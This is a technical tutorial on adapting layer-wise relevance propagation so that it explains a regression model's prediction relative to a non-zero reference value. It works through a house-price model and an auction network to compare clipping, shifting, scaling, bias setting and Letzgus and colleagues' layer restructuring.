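# Explaining regression outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation relative to a non-zero reference value

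## What relevance propagation does and why it measures from zero

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network by dividing the output number among the input features. Each feature's share is a score called its attribution. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the features are pixels and the scores form a coloured map over the picture.

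A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a price, an age or the energy of a molecule, whereas a classifier sorts inputs into categories. Researchers have used LRP on regression models too, mostly without adapting it, which Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues discourage in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021). One of their objections is that LRP's shares add up to the whole output, counted from zero. Suppose a model prices a house at 1,200 (in thousands of dollars) and the owner wants to know why it is not the usual 1,000. The owner needs shares that add up to the difference of 200, but LRP gives shares that add up to 1,200.

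### A linear model already needs a reference

A hypothetical linear model prices a house at 8 per square metre, plus 100 per room, plus a constant 100. A house with 100 square metres and three rooms is therefore priced at 800 + 300 + 100 = 1,200. Size contributes 800, rooms contribute 300, and the constant 100 comes from neither.

In general such a model is f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, with a weight wᵢ for each feature and a constant b, the bias. To place the bias, one picks an input x̃ at which the model outputs zero, a root point. Because f(x̃) = 0, the bias must equal −Σᵢ wᵢx̃ᵢ, and substituting this gives

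f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

The sum no longer contains the bias. Each term is the attribution of one feature, and together the terms add up to f(x) exactly. However, the house model has infinitely many root points, and different ones give different attributions. With "0 square metres, −1 room" as x̃, size gets 800 and rooms get 400. With "−12.5 square metres, 0 rooms", size gets 900 and rooms get 300. Both pairs add up to 1,200, and neither reference describes a possible house. Attributions therefore depend on a reference even in a model this simple, whether or not the user chose that reference.

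When attributions add up to the quantity explained, the property is called conservation, completeness, or efficiency. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature, lacks this property. For the house model, it returns 8 and 100 for every house.

### Passing the output back through the layers

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Neuron k takes the activations aⱼ of the neurons below it, multiplies each by a weight wⱼₖ, and adds the products zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ and a bias bₖ to get zₖ. In a ReLU network, it then outputs zₖ if zₖ is positive and zero otherwise.

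LRP runs through the same network backwards. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to f(x). Every neuron k passes its relevance Rₖ down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and every neuron j adds up what arrives from above:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ.

The procedure repeats until it reaches the input features. It needs one forward and one backward pass, so it works on networks with thousands of inputs. The Shapley value of a feature is the average effect on the output of adding that feature to every possible subset of the others. Shapley values also conserve the output, but Letzgus and colleagues put their practical limit at 15 or 20 features for most problems.

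If the fractions zⱼₖ / zₖ add up to one at every neuron, the total relevance is the same in every layer, and the input attributions add up to f(x). Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, compare this to Kirchhoff's laws, under which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by this constraint and left the formula open, so many propagation rules qualify. They also showed that the constraint guarantees little. For example, dividing f(x) in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution satisfies it, but gives every feature the sign of the prediction, including features that contributed in the opposite direction.

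Four rules cover most current practice. The table applies them to one neuron without a bias, whose three inputs contribute 6, 2 and −4. Its output is 4, which for simplicity is also the network's output, so Rₖ = 4. A superscript plus means that negative values are set to zero.

| Rule | Fraction of Rₖ passed to neuron j | Relevance of the three inputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | zⱼₖ / zₖ | 6, 2, −4 | 4 |
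| LRP-ε, with ε = 1 | zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) | 4.8, 1.6, −3.2 | 3.2 |
| LRP-γ, with γ = 0.5 | aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) | 4.5, 1.5, −2 | 4 |
| LRP-α1β0 | zⱼₖ⁺ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁺ | 3, 1, 0 | 4 |

LRP-0 uses the contributions unchanged. Its fractions grow without limit as the divisor zₖ approaches zero, which happens when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. LRP-ε prevents this by slightly enlarging the divisor, but some relevance is lost (0.8 out of 4 here, with an ε far larger than usual to make the loss visible). *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) therefore counts LRP-ε among the few rules whose fractions do not even add up to a constant.

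LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, which damps the negative ones and usually moves the divisor away from zero, without losing any relevance. LRP-α1β0 drops the negative contributions. It belongs to a family of rules that weight positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. LRP-γ approaches LRP-α1β0 as γ grows, a known result that *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) builds on.

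Each of these formulas has an implicit reference value of zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes every rule as a way of moving a neuron's inputs until its output is zero, and the numbers in the table are consistent with this. LRP-0 reduces all three contributions to zero, removing 6, 2 and −4. LRP-α1β0 halves only the positive contributions, which leaves 3 + 1 − 4 = 0 and removes 3 and 1. LRP-γ cuts the positive contributions by three quarters and the negative one by half, which leaves 1.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 0 and removes 4.5, 1.5 and −2. Each neuron reaches zero separately, and in general no single input to the network corresponds to all of these zeros.

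### What happens to the biases

Real networks have biases, and there are two ways to deal with them. With a bias of 1, the neuron above outputs 5.

The usual formula treats the bias as an extra neuron in the layer below, with a constant activation of 1. The bias then receives a fifth of the relevance, and the three inputs receive 6, 2 and −4, which add up to 4 instead of 5. Bach and colleagues show that, in general, the inputs together receive Rₖ · (1 − bₖ/zₖ). With a bias of −1, the output would be 3, but the inputs would still add up to 4. Over many layers these discrepancies accumulate, and the sum of the input attributions may end up far from f(x).

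The alternative is to leave the bias out of the divisor. The inputs then receive 7.5, 2.5 and −5, which add up to 5 as conservation requires. But these scores now include the bias, which the inputs did not produce, and they can be far larger than the output. If the contributions were 6, 2 and −7.9 and the bias 4.9, the output would again be 5, but the rule would assign 300, 100 and −395. So the user gives up either an exact sum or some of the meaning of the individual scores.

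With biases included, LRP-0 turns out to be a familiar quantity. Write cₖ for Rₖ/aₖ at an active neuron, where aₖ = zₖ. The rule becomes Rⱼ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ, summed over the active neurons, and therefore cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ. This is the chain rule for the derivative of the output with respect to aⱼ. At the output c equals 1, and at the bottom of the network the attribution of feature i is

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

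the gradient times the input. For the house model this gives 800 and 300, with 100 left to the bias. It also follows that LRP-0 does not blow up when one uses it throughout a ReLU network in this form, since Rₖ shrinks along with zₖ. The small divisor does its damage when biases are left out or rules mixed. Letzgus and colleagues find the plain version noisy all the same, and this is their reason for preferring LRP-γ.

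### How people choose a rule now

The choice of rule affects the explanation. Higgs and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos, and compared explanations at 500 points. LRP-ε and LRP-γ each had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, while LRP-α1β0 had a correlation of 0.68. They are wary of using rules that favour positive contributions in regression, because the balance between opposing influences is often what needs explaining in a physical system. However, they accept LRP-α1β0 for a network that predicts radar reflectivity, because its output cannot be negative and its users care about extremes.

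Many practitioners use different rules for different layers, which according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) produces maps more faithful to the model than any single rule does. Recommendations for individual layers differ. The same work places LRP-γ in the upper layers of deep classifiers, whereas Letzgus and colleagues favour a larger γ especially in the lower layers.

Pahde (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, called the search for good parameter values "barely researched and often neglected". The supplement to the conference version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, which Binder and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, reports tests of γ on three image classifiers with 1,000 test images. The tests alter the most relevant parts of the input first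 and measure how fast the prediction score falls, an approach that Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) describe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Explanations got worse when γ was too low. In an example from one of the networks, SwinV2-Tiny, a γ of 10 was too low and 1,000 was suitable, while an automatically tuned variant worked with 10. At 1,000 the rule is very nearly LRP-α1β0. Higgs and colleagues raise doubts about LRP-α1β0, so it seems unwise to carry such values over to regression without a fresh test.

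### Where zero means something

For a classifier, zero is a sensible reference value. Bach and colleagues assume that the output is positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent, so the model is most uncertain at zero. If the output is a probability, they first subtract 0.5. Positive relevance is then evidence for the object and negative relevance is evidence against it, and asking why an image was classified as a cat is the same as asking why the output is above zero.

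A regression output has no such threshold. House buyers don't usually compare a price with zero, and few people who see an estimated age of 45 wonder why it isn't zero. Sometimes zero is only a convention, as with temperature, where 15.4 degrees Celsius and 288.55 kelvin are the same forecast. Chemists who divide a molecule's atomisation energy among its atoms do want to explain the whole amount, because zero stands for the separated atoms. But in an example from Letzgus and colleagues, a chemist may also ask why a model predicts an energy of 2,500 kilojoules per mole and not 1,000. An explanation measured from zero would then also cover the first 1,000, which the chemist didn't ask about.

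Regression has an advantage over classification because its outputs have units. A classifier's score is an abstract number, and users mostly look at which features rank highest. When a regression output is in dollars and the attributions add up to it, as conservation requires, the attributions are in dollars too, and someone can use them to set a price. Sensitivities can't be used this way because they are in units such as dollars per square metre and don't add up to a price. Rescaling arbitrary scores until they add up to the output isn't enough either. Letzgus and colleagues point out that any method can pass the conservation test that way, and that the rescaled scores are unlikely to reflect what each feature contributed.

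What the house owner wants explained is therefore a different function,

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ,

where ỹ is the reference value, here 1,000. The attributions should add up to g(x) = 200 and stay in thousands of dollars. In the linear model this is easy to arrange: take a reference input x̃ that the model prices at 1,000 instead of at zero. Against a house of 75 square metres with three rooms, size gets all 200. Against one of 100 square metres with a single room, the rooms get it. For a non-linear model the choice of a reference input is harder, and LRP in its standard form does not take one. It has the output at the top, the activations below, and rules that take each neuron's output down to zero. The task is to make those rules distribute 200 instead of 1,200, and to have each share reflect what its feature did to lift the price above 1,000.

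## Why subtracting the reference from the output is not enough

The house owner could run LRP as usual and subtract the 1,000 either from the output before the backward pass or from the finished shares after it. To test whether this works, Letzgus and colleagues use an auction model for which the correct answer is plain. Two people bid 1,100 and 900 for an item, and it sells at the higher bid, so the model is f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) and its output is 1,100. The seller thinks the item is worth 1,000 and would not have sold it for less.

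If an item sells at auction for 1,100 and the reference price is 1,000, the correct attributions are 100 for the high bidder and 0 for the low bidder. The low bidder would not have bought the item even at 1,000, so the extra 100 is due entirely to the high bidder.

When the price is measured from zero, the two bidders share the credit, because either of them alone would have raised it most of the way. A bidder's Shapley value is the average amount their bid adds to the price over both orders of arrival. If the high bid arrives first, it adds 1,100 and the low bid adds nothing. If the low bid arrives first, it adds 900 and the high bid adds 200. The averages are 650 for the high bidder and 450 for the low bidder. So the low bidder should get 450 when the reference value is zero, but nothing when it is 1,000.

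### Clipping the function

Computing Shapley values for g(x) = f(x) − 1,000 again gives 650 and 450, because every term in a Shapley value is a difference between two outputs and the constant cancels. The shares add up to 1,100, which is the rise in g from −1,000 with no bids to 100 with both. They do not add up to g's output of 100 because an auction without bids is a root point of f but not of g.

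One option is to measure each bidder's contribution from a different pair of bids, chosen so that the price is exactly 1,000. Many pairs meet this condition, and they give different answers. If the starting bids are 1,000 and 0, the high bidder receives a relevance of 100 and the low bidder 0. If they are 0 and 1,000, the relevances are 150 and −50. Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging over many such root points, which makes the result less arbitrary but takes much more computation.

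Their other suggestion is to clip the function at zero:

g⁺(x) = max(0, f(x) − ỹ).

With no bids, g⁺ is now zero, so the original root point works again. The high bid alone gives 100, the low bid alone gives 0, and both together give 100. The high bidder therefore adds 100 in either order and the low bidder adds nothing, which is correct.

Clipping works only if the reference value lies between zero and f(x). If the seller had hoped for 1,500, g⁺ would be zero at the actual bids, leaving nothing to divide among them to explain the shortfall of 400. With a reference value below zero, g⁺ would be positive even without bids, and the root point would be lost again. A mirrored version, min(0, f(x) − ỹ), handles negative predictions with a reference value between the prediction and zero. Neither version can explain a positive prediction that is below the reference value, such as a house price of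 900 when the usual price is 1,000.

Clipping can also distort the answer where it does apply. In the linear house model, size contributed 800, rooms 300 and the constant 100. Neither size nor rooms can push the price above 1,000 without the other, so the clipped function gives each of them 100, as if they mattered equally. Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge that clipping may introduce bias, but they expect less bias from it than from picking a new root point. They use clipped Shapley values as the standard for judging LRP, so their standard isn't neutral, although it matches common sense in the auction example.

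### The auction as a neural network

LRP needs a network, and three ReLU neurons are enough to compute the higher of two positive bids:

max(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂)⁺ + ½(x₁ − x₂)⁺ + ½(x₂ − x₁)⁺.

For bids of 1,100 and 900, the sum neuron (x₁ + x₂)⁺ has an activation of 2,000, the difference neuron (x₁ − x₂)⁺ has 200, and the reversed difference neuron has 0. Halving these activations and adding them gives 1,000 + 100 + 0 = 1,100. The sum neuron therefore contributes the average bid, and the difference neuron contributes the amount by which the winning bid exceeds that average.

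In their tests, Letzgus and colleagues set γ to 2.5 in the lower layer and 0 in the upper one. With these settings, the output in the auction example passes a relevance of 1,000 to the sum neuron and 100 to the difference neuron. The sum neuron divides its 1,000 in proportion to the bids, into 550 and 450. At the difference neuron, LRP-γ multiplies the positive weight by 3.5 and leaves the negative one unchanged, so the contributions are 3,850 and −900, and the fractions are 3,850/2,950 and −900/2,950. The difference neuron's 100 is therefore split into 130.5 for the high bidder and −30.5 for the low bidder. The totals are 680.5 for the high bidder and 419.5 for the low bidder, each 30.5 away from the Shapley value.

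As an explanation measured from zero, this is decent. The seller still needs to get from 1,100 to 100.

### Lowering the bias, shifting and scaling

The most direct method is to lower the output bias from 0 to −1,000. The network then outputs 100, as g requires. But if LRP treats the bias as an extra neuron, the output passes 1,000 to the sum neuron, 100 to the difference neuron and −1,000 to the bias. The relevance of the two hidden neurons hasn't changed, so the bidders still get 680.5 and 419.5. The change only adds a share of −1,000 that isn't assigned to either bidder, which Letzgus and colleagues call an "unexplained term". Changing the output bias doesn't change the zero inside each propagation rule. Clipping the output wouldn't help either, because a backward pass only uses activations at the actual bids, where the clipped and unclipped functions are both 100.

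The other two methods leave the network unchanged and adjust the shares after they are computed. Shifting subtracts an equal part of the reference value ỹ from the share of each of the d features, so Rᵢ becomes Rᵢ − ỹ/d. Scaling multiplies all shares by the same factor, so Rᵢ becomes Rᵢ · (y − ỹ)/y, where y is the prediction. The table compares the results with the clipped Shapley values for several reference values. Each cell gives the high bidder's share first.

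| Reference value | Amount to explain | Shapley, clipped | Shifted LRP | Scaled LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 650, 450 | 680.5, 419.5 | 680.5, 419.5 |
| 500 | 600 | 400, 200 | 430.5, 169.5 | 371.2, 228.8 |
| 900 | 200 | 200, 0 | 230.5, −30.5 | 123.7, 76.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100, 0 | 180.5, −80.5 | 61.9, 38.1 |

Every pair of values adds up to the right amount. But with a reference of 1,000, shifting assigns the low bidder −80.5, as if that bid had lowered the price, though the item would still have sold for 1,100 without it. Scaling assigns the same bidder 38.1 of the surplus, even though only the other bidder contributed to it.

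Shifting does rather well up to 900. Its error is 30.5, the same as LRP's at the start, because both bidders contribute equally to that part of the price. Above 900 the low bidder contributes nothing, but shifting still subtracts from both. It also subtracts from features that have no effect. If the model had a third input that didn't affect the price, LRP would give it 0, and shifting would change this to −333.3. In a photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, shifting an age estimate by 40 years would subtract 0.001 years from every pixel's relevance, including those in the empty background.

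Scaling leaves an irrelevant feature's relevance at zero, and it was the better of the two in the tests by Letzgus and colleagues, but it never changes the proportions. It divides the money 62–38 between the bidders at every reference value, while the correct division moves from 59–41 at a reference value of zero to 100–0 at 900. The scaling factor also turns negative when the prediction is below the reference value. Against a hoped-for price of 1,200, the high bidder would get −61.9 and the low bidder −38.1, so the high bidder would get most of the blame for the shortfall despite coming closest to 1,200.

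Changing the propagation rule doesn't fix this. LRP-α1β0 happens to give the exact Shapley values for a reference of zero, 650 and 450, but scaling them gives 59.1 and 40.9 instead of the correct 100 and 0. LRP-0 assigns all 1,100 to the high bidder, so scaling gives the correct shares, but only by coincidence. With a reference value of 500, the same method gives 600 and 0, when the correct shares are 400 and 200.

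Leaving the lowered bias out of the propagation rule doesn't help either. The output's 100 is still split 10 to 1 between the sum neuron and the difference neuron, so the bidders get 61.9 and 38.1, which for this network is the same result as scaling.

### Why no correction of the finished shares can work

No formula that uses only the finished shares, the output and the reference value can be right for every model. Suppose that two donors pledge 680.5 and 419.5 to a fund, and a model adds up the pledges. LRP gives the donors 680.5 and 419.5. The shares, the output and the reference value are the same as in the auction, but the answer should be different. Neither pledge reaches 1,000 alone, so the clipped Shapley values are 50 and 50, whereas in the auction they are 100 and 0. The formula would return the same result for both models, so it would be wrong for at least one.

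The missing information is inside the network. In the auction, the difference neuron separates the bidders, but it receives only an eleventh of the relevance, and the sum neuron's relevance obscures its effect. Letzgus and colleagues point out that, more generally, a network may not separate its coarse effects from its fine ones well enough to explain small variations around the reference value. LRP has merged the two kinds of effect by the time the relevance reaches the inputs.

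Conservation is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because it fixes only the sum of the scores. Letzgus (2024) calls conservation crucial in a thesis on explaining regression networks. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) sets a stricter standard, calling an explanation consistent if it conserves the output and contains no negative scores. The scaled shares of 61.9 and 38.1 also meet this standard.

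### Turning the question into a classification

Since LRP works well for classifiers, one could also train a classifier to predict whether the price exceeds 1,000 and explain its output. Zero would then mark the boundary between prices above and below 1,000. Researchers have often done this. *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (2019) describes the existing LRP rules as poorly suited to regression, explains the outputs of classifiers, and calls for a version of LRP made for regression.

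Letzgus and colleagues object that knowing a decision boundary reveals little about the function on either side of it. They give three functions of the price P that all cross 1,000 at P = 1,000: P itself, tanh(P − 1,000) + 1,000 and P²/1,000. A classifier built on any of them would make the same decisions, but at a price of 1,100 they exceed 1,000 by 100, 1 and 210 respectively. Only the first is the seller's surplus, and the classification task gives no reason to choose it over the others.

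An explanation of the classifier could still show correctly that the high bidder was decisive, but not how much money that bidder contributed, because the score is no longer in units of money. The seller would also need a new classifier for each reference value. And the seller would learn how the classifier decides, which may differ from how the original model computed 1,100.

### Setting the bias before training

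Some regression outputs are already differences. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the outputs of the biomechanical models lie between −1 and 1 and indicate whether a muscle's activation should fall, stay constant or rise. Zero means "no change", and the paper uses it as the reference value without correction.

A similar arrangement is possible for quantities that don't start out as differences. In *Towards the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Multi-modal Neuroimaging*, Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks to estimate people's age from brain scans. The 2,016 participants were aged 18 to 82, with a mean age of 57.32. Before training, the researchers set the output bias to this mean and all other biases near zero. They then read positive relevance as evidence for a higher age and negative relevance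 as evidence for a lower one.

To check this reading, they ran a simulation with 2,000 artificial images of rings, whose edges wore away with age and which collected bright lesions from the age of 40. The output bias was 51.1, the mean age in this sample. The relevance added up to a positive number when the network predicted more than 51.1 years and to a negative number when it predicted less. Lesions and worn edges mostly received positive relevance, and intact areas mostly negative. The comparison of the maps was only a visual one, without statistical tests, but the signs of the totals are good evidence that the reference had moved. Shares of a whole age, counted from zero, could not add up to a negative number. (The paper also states the usual conservation formula, with shares that add up to f(x), which can't literally hold here.)

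A bias of 57.32 works for the brain-age network, while a bias of −1,000 did nothing for the auction, because the brain-age bias was in place during training. In the auction network, the hidden neurons had been trained to produce the whole price, and lowering the bias afterwards didn't change them. In the brain-age network, the bias supplied 57.32 years from the start, so training only had to fit the hidden neurons to each person's deviation from that age. When LRP treats the output bias as an extra neuron, the last hidden layer receives the prediction minus the bias used during training, which is 7.68 years for someone with a predicted age of 65.

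This holds exactly for the mean only if the bias stays at the mean. The first paper describes 57.32 as a starting value, whereas *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues, 2025) describes the bias as "fixed to the mean age". If training can move the bias, the reference value is the bias's final value. Users may also have a comparison other than the mean in mind. The median age of the participants was 63, so a predicted age of 60 would count as old relative to the mean even though more than half of the participants were older.

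The division of relevance among the inputs also remains open to doubt, because a network can produce a deviation of 7.68 years, like a whole age, from large effects that nearly cancel. In addition, the new reference applies only to the output, so the explanations in the 2025 study still compared the image with a black one. In one type of scan, fluid-filled spaces around blood vessels have an intensity of about zero, and LRP gives no relevance to a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of zero intensity, even if its darkness is informative. The researchers therefore widened their maps of these spaces by one or two voxels to pick up relevance at the edges.

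Setting the bias in advance takes almost no extra work if one is about to train a network anyway, but it doesn't help someone who already has a trained network. It also provides only one reference value. To explain the same prediction relative to an age of 40, one would have to retrain the network or find a way to change its upper layers so that its hidden neurons also measure relative to 40.

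## Rewriting the last layers so that the network outputs the difference

Letzgus and colleagues change the upper layers without any training, a method they call restructuring. They replace the last two layers of a trained network with a slightly larger pair that outputs f(x) − ỹ and whose hidden neurons have new zero points. They derive the new layers from the old ones algebraically, so the predictions stay the same apart from the subtraction of ỹ. The idea resembles neuralization, in which researchers convert other kinds of models, such as kernel machines, into neural networks that compute the same function.

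The change has to be made below the output neuron. *XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) describes the output as a one-dimensional bottleneck, because everything the hidden layers compute has to pass through one number. Layers added after the output can shift or clip that number, but they can't separate the effects that went into it.

### Step 1: moving the reference into the hidden layer

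The method assumes that the network ends in a layer of ReLU neurons followed by a linear layer. With hidden activations aⱼ, output weights wⱼ and an output bias b, the prediction is

y = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ + b.

To subtract ỹ, one assigns each hidden neuron a reference activation ãⱼ, such that Σⱼ ãⱼwⱼ = ỹ. Then

y − ỹ = Σⱼ (aⱼ − ãⱼ)wⱼ + b.

In the auction, the three hidden neurons had activations of 2,000 (the sum of the bids), 200 (their difference) and 0 (the reversed difference), and each had an output weight of ½. For a reference value of 1,000, the reference activations must therefore add up to 2,000. Letzgus and colleagues choose among the many possible combinations with a strategy called flooding, which here gives 1,900, 100 and 0. Subtracting these from the original activations leaves 100, 100 and 0, and half of that total is the seller's surplus of 100. The sum and difference neurons now contribute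 50 each, whereas the sum neuron previously contributed ten times as much as the difference neuron.

### Step 2: turning each shifted neuron into three ordinary ones

After step 1, each hidden neuron contributes ρ(zⱼ) − ãⱼ, where ρ is the ReLU function and zⱼ is the neuron's weighted input, including its own bias bⱼ. The subtraction comes after the ReLU, and the usual propagation rules don't cover neurons of this form. Letzgus and colleagues therefore replace each one with three ordinary ReLU neurons:

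ρ(z) − ã = ρ(z − ã) + ρ(−z) − ρ(−z + ã).

With a positive ã, there are three cases to check:

- If z is at or above ã, only the first copy can be active, and it gives z − ã. With ã = 100 and z = 250, the result is 150.
- If z lies between 0 and ã, only the third copy is active. It has an activation of ã − z, which the minus sign turns into z − ã. With z = 40, the result is −60.
- If z is below 0, the second and third copies are active, and they give −z − (ã − z) = −ã. With z = −50, the result is 50 − 150 = −100. This is correct because the original neuron outputs 0.

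To build the copies, one changes only signs and biases. The original neuron has incoming weights wᵢⱼ from the layer below.

| Copy | Incoming weights | Bias | Outgoing weight | Active when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ(z − ã) | wᵢⱼ | bⱼ − ãⱼ | wⱼ | z > ã |
| ρ(−z) | −wᵢⱼ | −bⱼ | wⱼ | z < 0 |
| ρ(−z + ã) | −wᵢⱼ | ãⱼ − bⱼ | −wⱼ | z < ã |

A January 2023 revision of the paper corrects a sign error in this passage. The journal published its version in 2022, so anyone working from an older copy should first try one value of z from each range.

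The last hidden layer triples in size. In a network that Letzgus and colleagues trained to estimate age from photographs of faces, for example, it would grow from 256 neurons to 768. Neurons with a reference activation of zero don't need to be replaced, though, because their second and third copies cancel exactly.

### Why the new network can still give the old explanation

Restructuring the last layers adds the same constant to the output for every input, so the gradient doesn't change. LRP-0 with biases included equals the gradient times the input, so it gives the same result for the rewritten network as for the original.

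In the auction, the sum neuron's first copy now computes 1,100 + 900 − 1,900 = 100 and has a relevance of 50. LRP-0 divides this relevance into 550 for the high bidder, 450 for the low bidder and −950 for the new bias. The difference neuron's first copy computes 1,100 − 900 − 100 = 100, and its relevance of 50 is divided into 550, −450 and −50. In total, the high bidder receives 1,100 and the low bidder 0, as in the original network, and the new biases receive −1,000. Lowering the output bias produced the same unexplained term, but here it is spread over the hidden layer.

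The explanation changes only if the propagation rule leaves the biases out or treats positive and negative weights differently. The table shows the resulting shares for several rules in the lower layer, with LRP-0 in the upper layer. The correct shares are 100 and 0.

| Rule in the lower layer | Biases | High bidder | Low bidder | Absorbed by biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | included | 1,100 | 0 | −1,000 |
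| LRP-0 | left out | 302.5 | −202.5 | 0 |
| LRP-γ, with γ = 2.5 | included | 105.3 | 15.1 | −20.4 |
| LRP-γ, with γ = 2.5 | left out | 92.8 | 7.2 | 0 |
| LRP-α1β0 | left out | 77.5 | 22.5 | 0 |

LRP-γ without biases does best. Its shares differ from the correct ones by 7.2, compared with 38.1 for scaling the original LRP-γ explanation. LRP-0 without biases does much worse than scaling, even though its shares add up to 100. This is because the difference neuron subtracts one large bid from another, so LRP-0 gives the bidders 5.5 and −4.5 times that neuron's relevance. In the original network, the low bidder's −450 from this neuron cancelled the 450 from the sum neuron. Restructuring reduces the sum neuron's relevance much more than the difference neuron's, so the two amounts no longer cancel.

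For LRP-0 and LRP-ε without biases, restructuring changes the relevance that hidden neuron j passes on from aⱼwⱼ to (aⱼ − ãⱼ)wⱼ, summed over its copies. The copies distribute this relevance in the same proportions as before, exactly for LRP-0 and approximately for LRP-ε with a small ε. Negating all the incoming weights of a copy doesn't affect these proportions, because the minus signs cancel in each fraction. With these rules, one could therefore skip step 2 and start the backward pass at the last hidden layer, with (aⱼ − ãⱼ)wⱼ as each neuron's relevance.

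Rules that depend on the sign of the weights need the copies, but can fail on them. Suppose the seller hoped for 1,200 and the reference activations are 2,200, 200 and 0. The sum neuron's third copy then has an activation of 200 and contributes −100, the whole shortfall. Both of its incoming weights are negative because the copy reverses them. LRP-γ without biases still splits the shortfall into −55 and −45, but LRP-α1β0 divides by zero because there are no positive contributions. If LRP-α1β0 includes the bias, the bias receives all of the −100.

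The choice of LRP rule for the upper layer also matters. In the surplus example, the reversed difference neuron was inactive in the original network, but if one triples it anyway, two of its copies are active and contribute +100 and −100. Under LRP-0, these contributions cancel. LRP-γ with γ = 2.5 in the upper layer would give more weight to the positive one, so the pair would receive a net relevance of 41.7 out of 100, even though the original neuron had no effect on the price. Using γ = 0 in the upper layer, as in the tests by Letzgus and colleagues, prevents this.

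Their settings for the face-age network also fit this analysis. For the fully connected layers, including the rewritten ones, they used LRP-ε and ignored the biases, and for the convolutional layers below they kept LRP-α1β0. This lets the reference value reach the explanation and avoids the division by zero. The auction suggests that the settings don't protect against large scores of opposite sign, since LRP-ε with a small ε behaves almost like LRP-0.

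### The output bias that remains

The formula from step 1 still contains the output bias b, which can distort the explanation. Suppose a network prices the house at 1,200, with 1,100 from the hidden layer and 100 from the output bias. If the reference activations account for the full reference value of 1,000, subtracting them leaves 100 from the hidden layer and 100 from the bias. LRP can then either treat the bias as an extra neuron, so that the features share only 100 of the 200 the owner asked about, or leave the bias out and double every feature's share to make up the sum.

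The remedy is to require

Σⱼ ãⱼwⱼ = ỹ − b

instead of Σⱼ ãⱼwⱼ = ỹ. Then y − ỹ = Σⱼ (aⱼ − ãⱼ)wⱼ, with no bias left over. For the house, the reference activations now account for 900, and the hidden layer has the full 200 to pass on. This makes sense because a house priced at 1,000 would include the same constant 100, so the constant can't explain any of the difference.

The correction matters most when the bias is large. The brain-age network had an output bias of 57.32 years, so for a predicted age of 65 its hidden layer contributed 7.68 years. The layers need no rewriting to explain this prediction relative to 57.32, and the corrected condition makes no change because ỹ − b is zero. The original condition would subtract another 57.32 from the hidden layer's contribution, leaving −49.64. If LRP counted the bias as a neuron, the scan would appear to make the person look almost 50 years younger.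 If LRP left the bias out, the relevances would sum to the correct 7.68, but every hidden neuron's relevance would have the wrong sign.

Restructuring leaves the biases further down as they were, so the shares add up exactly only if the rules leave out those biases too.

### Testing the sum

Two checks catch most mistakes. First, the rewritten network should output f(x) − ỹ for the input being explained and for a few others, because the restructuring should preserve the function for every input. Second, the attributions should add up to f(x) − ỹ. Small gaps are normal in this second check because LRP-ε always loses a little relevance. In their face-age experiment, Letzgus and colleagues report that the sums corresponded "approximately" to the difference between predicted age and reference value.

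The size of a larger gap often indicates its cause. In the auction, a sum of 1,100 instead of 100 means that the new biases have absorbed the reference value. If the sum is off by the output bias, the reference activations probably add up to ỹ instead of ỹ − b. A sum of exactly 1 means that the software replaced the output with 1 before the backward pass. Adding up the relevance after each layer shows where the gap begins.

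A correct sum doesn't guarantee correct shares, so it helps to repeat the calculation with several reference values and compare the shares. If they never change, the reference value is only scaling the old explanation, unless the model is one for which the shares should stay the same.

### Software and its default settings

The paper's code is available as a notebook, restructuring_implementation.ipynb. Its function findaref() chooses the reference activations by flooding, and restructure_model() rewrites the top layers. According to the repository's Ecosyste.ms index page, *Toward Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Regression Models*, the notebook depends on fixed library versions from around 2022, including PyTorch 1.11.0, and the project has no formal releases. The notebook will probably need updating before use today, and its handling of the output bias is worth checking.

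The notebook doesn't include LRP. Its instructions recommend Zennit, a library that attaches propagation rules to the layers of a PyTorch model. These rules replace the gradient in PyTorch's backward pass. Other LRP libraries can also handle the rewritten network because it consists of standard layers, but their defaults may not suit regression.

One such default sets the relevance of the output neuron. According to Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, the setting normalize_output_relevance is on by default in the Julia package RelevancePropagation.jl. The package then starts from a relevance of 1, whatever the network's output. This is usually harmless for a classifier, but in regression it removes the unit. The best pair of shares in the auction, 92.8 and 7.2, would become 0.928 and 0.072.

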